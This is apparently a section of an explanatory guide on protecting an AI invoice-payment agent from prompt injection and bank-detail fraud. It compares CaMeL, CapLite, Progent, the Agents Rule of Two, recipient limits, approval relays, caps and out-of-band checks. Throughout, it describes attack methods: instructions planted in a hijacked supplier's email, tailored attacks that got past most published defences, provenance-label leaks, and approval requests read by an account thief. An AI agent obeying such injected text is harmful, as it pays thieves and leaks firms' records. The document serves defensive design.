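The payments firm can withhold from the model the tool that changes bank details. It can also design the payment tool to accept an invoice number but no account number, and have ordinary code look up the account for the verified sender. Then even if the thief persuades the model, the model can't specify a new account. In the *Concordat* experiments, the drawback of such restrictions was what the model did when it couldn't act, which better instructions could address. The model therefore needs a tool for passing a message to the clerk and an instruction to use it when it can't act.

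Rules in code cover only the tools their author thought of. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that hand-written rules caught essentially every forbidden action in the group of office tasks they were written for, but almost none in the other groups tested. For example, a rule about posting to a Slack channel doesn't cover sending an email. If the payments firm later adds a refund tool, its payment rules may not cover that tool, so the software should refuse any tool call that the policy doesn't mention.

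Some systems have a model write the rules to save work. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested one such system, Progent, on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. The model-written rules let attacks through on 14 of the 15. Larger models did worse, partly because they were better at following the attacker's instructions. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest. The payments firm has one job and a handful of tools, so a person can write its policy.

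### Separating the reader from the actor

Even with a scope, the thief's text reaches the model that makes payments. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. One plans the task and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text. The other reads that text and has no tools. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes a looser version in which an exploring agent passes short, bounded hints to the agent that can act.

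Separating the planning model from the reading model protects the plan but not the data that goes into it. Suppose the plan is to pay the account listed on an invoice. If the reading model returns a thief's account number, the planning model's program runs as written and pays the thief.

CaMeL, a 2025 design, addresses this by tracking where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's main parts, which would handle an invoice roughly as follows.

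1. The planning model receives the firm's own instruction, such as to pay invoices that match open orders, along with descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python before any model reads the email.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When it reaches the email, it asks the reading model for the invoice number, the order number and the amount.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels.
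4. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a security policy.

The firm's policy could require the account number to come from its own supplier records. An account number that the thief got into the program would be labeled as coming from the thief's email, so the policy would block the payment. Labels for permitted readers protect information in a similar way. Another supplier's payment history can't go into a reply to supplier.example, because supplier.example isn't permitted to read it.

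All of this depends on the first label being right. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven systems that enforce security outside the model and found that none adequately specified how to assign the first labels. Designers who use an allowlist may be tempted to label a listed sender's mail as trusted, but that label would let the thief's account number pass every later check.

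*AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a model to look for prompt injections. One of the monitor's rules exempts content from the source named in the task, so if the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, instructions in that email don't count as an injection. This prevents false alarms when Alice is honest, but it also exempts anyone who has taken over her email account. The payments firm should label all supplier mail as untrusted, however reputable the supplier.

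### Security and lost usefulness

CaMeL stops nearly all attacks across evaluations, but results vary widely on how much work the agent can still do. The designers' figures, which Narisetty and colleagues cite, come from AgentDojo, the simulated office described earlier. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, used AgentDyn, a newer set of open-ended tasks. In the table, the designers' task-completion figures are from runs under attack, and the others are from runs without attacks.

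| Evaluation | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's designers, with o3 | 84% | 77% | None that the design was meant to stop |
| Garby and colleagues, with GPT-5.2 | 67% (CaMeL with its policy checks off) | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Xu and colleagues, average of 15 open-weight models | 59.4% | 24.9% | 20 of 13,935 |
| Wang and colleagues, with GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 0% | 0 of 560 |

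The choice of tasks explains some of the difference. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) object in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. A defence that sticks to its first plan therefore looks more practical on AgentDojo than it is. All 60 of their own tasks require replanning, and each includes at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a prompt on a checkout page to log in first.

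Weak models and missing documentation also contribute. On the worst-performing model Xu and colleagues tested, 68% of CaMeL's programs failed to run. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that the planning model needs the format of a tool's output in advance, but standard tool descriptions often omit it. Adding it is a small, one-time job.

AgentDyn's result is a serious objection to CaMeL as a defence for general assistants. Paying invoices is much more predictable, with nearly the same steps every time, so the firm could even have a programmer write and test the program once. If a supplier notes that an invoice replaces last week's, the fixed program can't handle it, and the email goes to the clerk.

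It's less clear whether the firm needs the labels as well as the division between reader and actor. Garby and colleagues sorted 144 combinations of task and attack into two groups. In one group of 97, the attack needed a step that would never appear in the plan for the user's task, so planning before reading was generally enough. Across two models, five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs with CaMeL's policy checks off and none succeeded in 588 with them on, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with the checks on.

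The trade-off may be better for the payments agent than it looks, because the agent's plan always includes a payment, which puts it among the 47 harder combinations. The attacks in this test also relied on planted instructions. When Choi and colleagues tested attacks that used false data, a quarter still succeeded against a system that separated the two models but had no policy. The firm can get most of the benefit with few drawbacks by strictly checking the source of the few values that matter, above all the account number.

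Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, allows exceptions. It can approve a particular piece of untrusted data in its plan, before reading it. With GPT-5.2 it completed 75% of tasks, and across three models only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking can establish that the payment details came from the file, but not whether they are genuine. The firm would create the same weakness by telling its agent to follow the payment instructions in suppliers' emails.

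The tracking can also have gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a program that starts with a public flag set to "rich" and changes it only if a secret account balance is low. When the balance is high, the flag never changes, so CaMeL still labels it public even though it reveals the balance. This kind of leak threatens the firm's private records more than its payments.

Xu and colleagues propose a stricter alternative, CapLite, which fixes the list of actions before reading any untrusted text. It then allows an action only if the user's request states the recipient, the amount and anything else that determines what the action affects. Otherwise it asks the user. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded. CapLite completed 28.1% of tasks, slightly more than CaMeL, and processed less than a fifth as much text.

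The payments firm can't copy this rule directly. A standing instruction to pay invoices doesn't include amounts, so the agent would have to ask about every payment. But the firm's order records could replace the user's request, and the agent would then pay only amounts that purchasing staff had already entered.

All these defences may do worse once attackers study them. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a test in which researchers tailored their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues note that defences outside the model have had little testing of this kind, and they tried it on Progent with a small model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a tailored attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The share of tasks completed fell from 45% to 27%. They caution that the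 tailored attack may have been weak, because disguising the harmful action as routine also made the agent less likely to carry it out.

Wang and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite the software around an agent after studying its failures. The best version cut the attack success rate from 50.4% to 3.0% and completed 28 of 60 tasks, one more than the original. Agents can therefore be made more secure with less loss of usefulness than the CaMeL results suggest, although this approach doesn't guarantee security. The researchers also evolved new attacks and kept 82 of them, 43 of which worked against all four of the other versions they tried.

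### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test for a design. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

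Meta's main example is an assistant that manages a user's email. One suggested configuration keeps B and C and removes A by accepting email only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, which is a sender allowlist. If a thief takes over one friend's account, the assistant has all three properties and nobody is supervising it.

The payments agent has the same problem, since it can see supplier records and make payments. If a listed sender is assumed to be hostile, the agent has all three properties, so the rule requires supervision or a different design. The firm could split the agent so that one component reads the email and another handles records and payments. The fields passed between them would still contain the thief's data, so the second component has to check them.

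Willison considered the rule the best practical advice available at the time. He later objected, commenting as simonw, that an agent with only A and C can still do harm. In invoice fraud, for example, a thief who can trigger a payment doesn't need to see any private data. Meta warns that following the rule isn't enough, and that a design can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

### Replies to a hostile sender

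Limits on whom an agent can write to are among the easiest to enforce. Nylas, which provides email services for software developers, recommends checking every recipient against a list in ordinary code before sending. It suggests first running the agent for at least 14 days without sending anything, so that staff can inspect the recipients it would have chosen, and then starting with a cap of 50 emails an hour and 200 a day.

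A recipient allowlist stops the payments agent from sending records to unlisted addresses. But the agent has to reply to its suppliers, so supplier.example will be on the list, and an attacker with access to the supplier's billing mailbox can read whatever the agent sends there.

The usual advice about replies fails for the same reason. In one group of AgentRedBench scenarios, text in an email tells the agent to confirm receipt at a different address, which belongs to the attacker. Dingeto and Leeney recommend always replying to the source of the original message instead of taking an address from the body. Nylas similarly takes the permitted recipients from the original message's From and Reply-To fields. This works when an outsider has planted text in an honest sender's message, but if the sender is the attacker, replies to either address may reach the attacker.

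In other scenarios, the reply goes to the right person but contains text the attacker chose. Nylas concedes in its advice on prompt injection that a recipient list can't detect a hostile message to a valid recipient.

The firm therefore has to limit what a reply can contain. While the agent handles an email from supplier.example, its tools should return only that supplier's records. Ordinary code can then fill in a template with the invoice number and payment date. A thief may still learn which invoices are outstanding, but nothing about the other 49 suppliers.

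A filter on incoming text would add little here. Attacks in AgentRedBench's main set succeeded 32% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Dingeto and Leeney trained a small classifier to stop them, and it caught 99.2% of attacks on services it had not seen in training, with no false alarms in 110 ordinary cases. But it recognises attacks by surface signs, such as fake audit notices, which a plain invoice with a new account number doesn't have.

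### Context from other senders

OpenClaw's three context-visibility settings ("all", "allowlist" and "allowlist_quote") determine how much text from unlisted senders reaches the model along with a listed sender's request. Suppose an attacker has taken over the chat account of Ana, who is on the list. Messages from her account reach the model under all three settings. The "allowlist" setting removes text from an unlisted accomplice, but the attacker can paste that text into a message from Ana's account. The stricter settings protect Ana from instructions hidden in unlisted senders' text, but do little once an attacker controls her account.

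Separating conversations is more useful against a hostile listed sender. By default, OpenClaw puts everyone's direct messages into one session, so Ana's text can still be in the model's context when somebody else makes a request. Another setting gives each sender a separate session. OpenClaw recommends separate installations for users who might attack each other.

The payments firm could start a new conversation for every email and load only the relevant supplier's records. If it also kept the agent's long-term notes separate for each supplier, a thief at supplier.example couldn't leave an instruction for the model to find while handling another supplier's invoice.

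### Approval through a hijacked account

Asking a person before each risky action helps only if the question reaches the right person. Claude Code's permission relay lets users approve commands from a chat app. It generates a random five-letter ID for each request and sends it to the user's chat account with the name of the tool, a short description and up to 200 characters of the command or other input. The user replies "yes" or "no" followed by the ID, and Claude Code accepts the answer only if the ID matches an open request.

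The ID is five letters drawn from a set of 25 (l is left out because it looks like a 1), which gives 25^5, or about 9.8 million, possibilities. The ID makes a blind guess impractical and stops an old answer from approving a new command. It doesn't stop someone who has taken over the chat account, because the software sends the ID there. They can request a harmful command, read the ID and approve the command.

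According to Anthropic, the prompt on the user's own computer also stays open, and the first answer counts. A user at the keyboard could therefore refuse before the thief approves. Each approval also covers only one action, but neither protection helps much while the user is asleep.

A better arrangement would use different accounts for requests and approvals, with a separate list of approvers. The payments firm can have its clerk approve payments in the accounting system, using a login that no supplier or chat account can reset. The approval screen should show the full new account number beside the old one, taken from the firm's records and not from the model's summary.

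Narisetty and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests stop reading what they approve. A clerk who has to confirm 100 payments a day will probably click through most of them, so the firm should require approval only for large payments and changes to supplier records.

### Caps, delays and reversible steps

A spending cap limits losses even when every other check has failed, because it doesn't depend on recognising the thief. With a cap of $2,000 a day for each supplier, a thief who controls one entry can take at most $10,000 in five days. The cap has to apply to the daily total, or the thief will split a large invoice into small ones. The firm also needs a cap across all suppliers, because if a shared mail provider exposed all 50 at once, the individual caps would still allow $100,000 a day.

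Delays give someone time to notice a fraud, but only if there is something to notice. Suppose the firm waits D days before the first payment to a new account, and that the time until someone discovers the fraud follows an exponential distribution with an average of m days. The chance of discovering it before the money leaves is

1 − e^(−D/m).

As an illustration, if the supplier finds out only when it chases a missing payment, after 45 days on average, a ten-day delay catches about 20% of frauds. If the firm immediately tells a second contact at the supplier about the change, and this cuts the average to five days, the same delay catches about 86%. The notice shouldn't go to the billing mailbox, where the thief would delete it.

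Reversible steps reduce the harm from a mistake. Nylas recommends that email agents write drafts where possible, because a person can delete a bad draft but can't recall a sent message. The payments agent could prepare payments for later release. The system can also hold a change of bank details as a proposal and keep using the old details, so cancelling the change leaves nothing to repair.

### Confirming through another channel

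Out-of-band confirmation means checking a request through a channel that the sender of the message doesn't control. For a change of bank details, a clerk can phone the supplier on a number from the original contract and ask someone there to read out the new account number. If the clerk reads it out instead and asks whether it's right, a busy person may just agree.

Confirming a request through a second channel doesn't help if the attacker controls that channel too. Calling the phone number in the email's signature fails for this reason, as does replying to the same address. Writing to another mailbox at supplier.example is only slightly better, because an attacker who controls the domain receives that message too. A supplier website has the same weakness if its passwords can be reset by email.

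The call doesn't protect against a dishonest billing clerk at the supplier who answers the phone. For large suppliers, the firm could also ask to speak to a second person, such as the finance director. If each of the 50 suppliers changed banks once every five years, the firm's clerk would make ten of these calls a year, which is few enough to do properly.

### A forged change of bank details

Suppose a thief has broken into the billing clerk's mailbox at supplier.example and replies to a real question from the payments agent. The reply contains an invoice for $1,800 that matches an open order for goods already delivered. It also gives a new account number and asks the firm to use it from now on. The system then applies each layer to the email in turn.

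| Layer | What happens | Effect on the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| DMARC and the allowlist | The email passes both | None |
| Entry for one address | The billing address matches | None |
| Separate conversation | The agent can see only supplier.example's records | Protects the other suppliers |
| Reader without tools | The reading model extracts the invoice number, amount and requested change | Keeps the thief's instructions away from the tools |
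| Scope | The software opens a case for the clerk and keeps the old bank details | Blocks the change for now |
| Payment tool | The software pays $1,800 to the account on file | Sends the money to the real supplier |
| Reply limits | The thief receives a template saying that the request is under review | Reveals little |
| Phone call | The supplier tells the clerk that it hasn't changed banks | Stops the change |

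The result doesn't depend on the reading model recognising the fraud. If the model misses the request to change the account, the payment tool still uses the account on file. If it returns a false amount, that amount won't match the order, and the invoice goes to the clerk.

The supplier also learns from the phone call that somebody else has access to its mailbox. The clerk can then block the address and look for earlier messages from the thief.

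The clerk is the weakest point, because the thief might write again, complain that the payment is late and persuade the clerk to approve the new account without phoning. The firm would then notify the supplier's second contact and hold payments to the new account for ten days. If the supplier reported the fraud on day 4, the thief would get nothing. If the second contact ignored the notice and the fraud was discovered on day 15, the thief could have received up to $10,000 over five days of payments, provided the clerk hadn't also released any larger ones.
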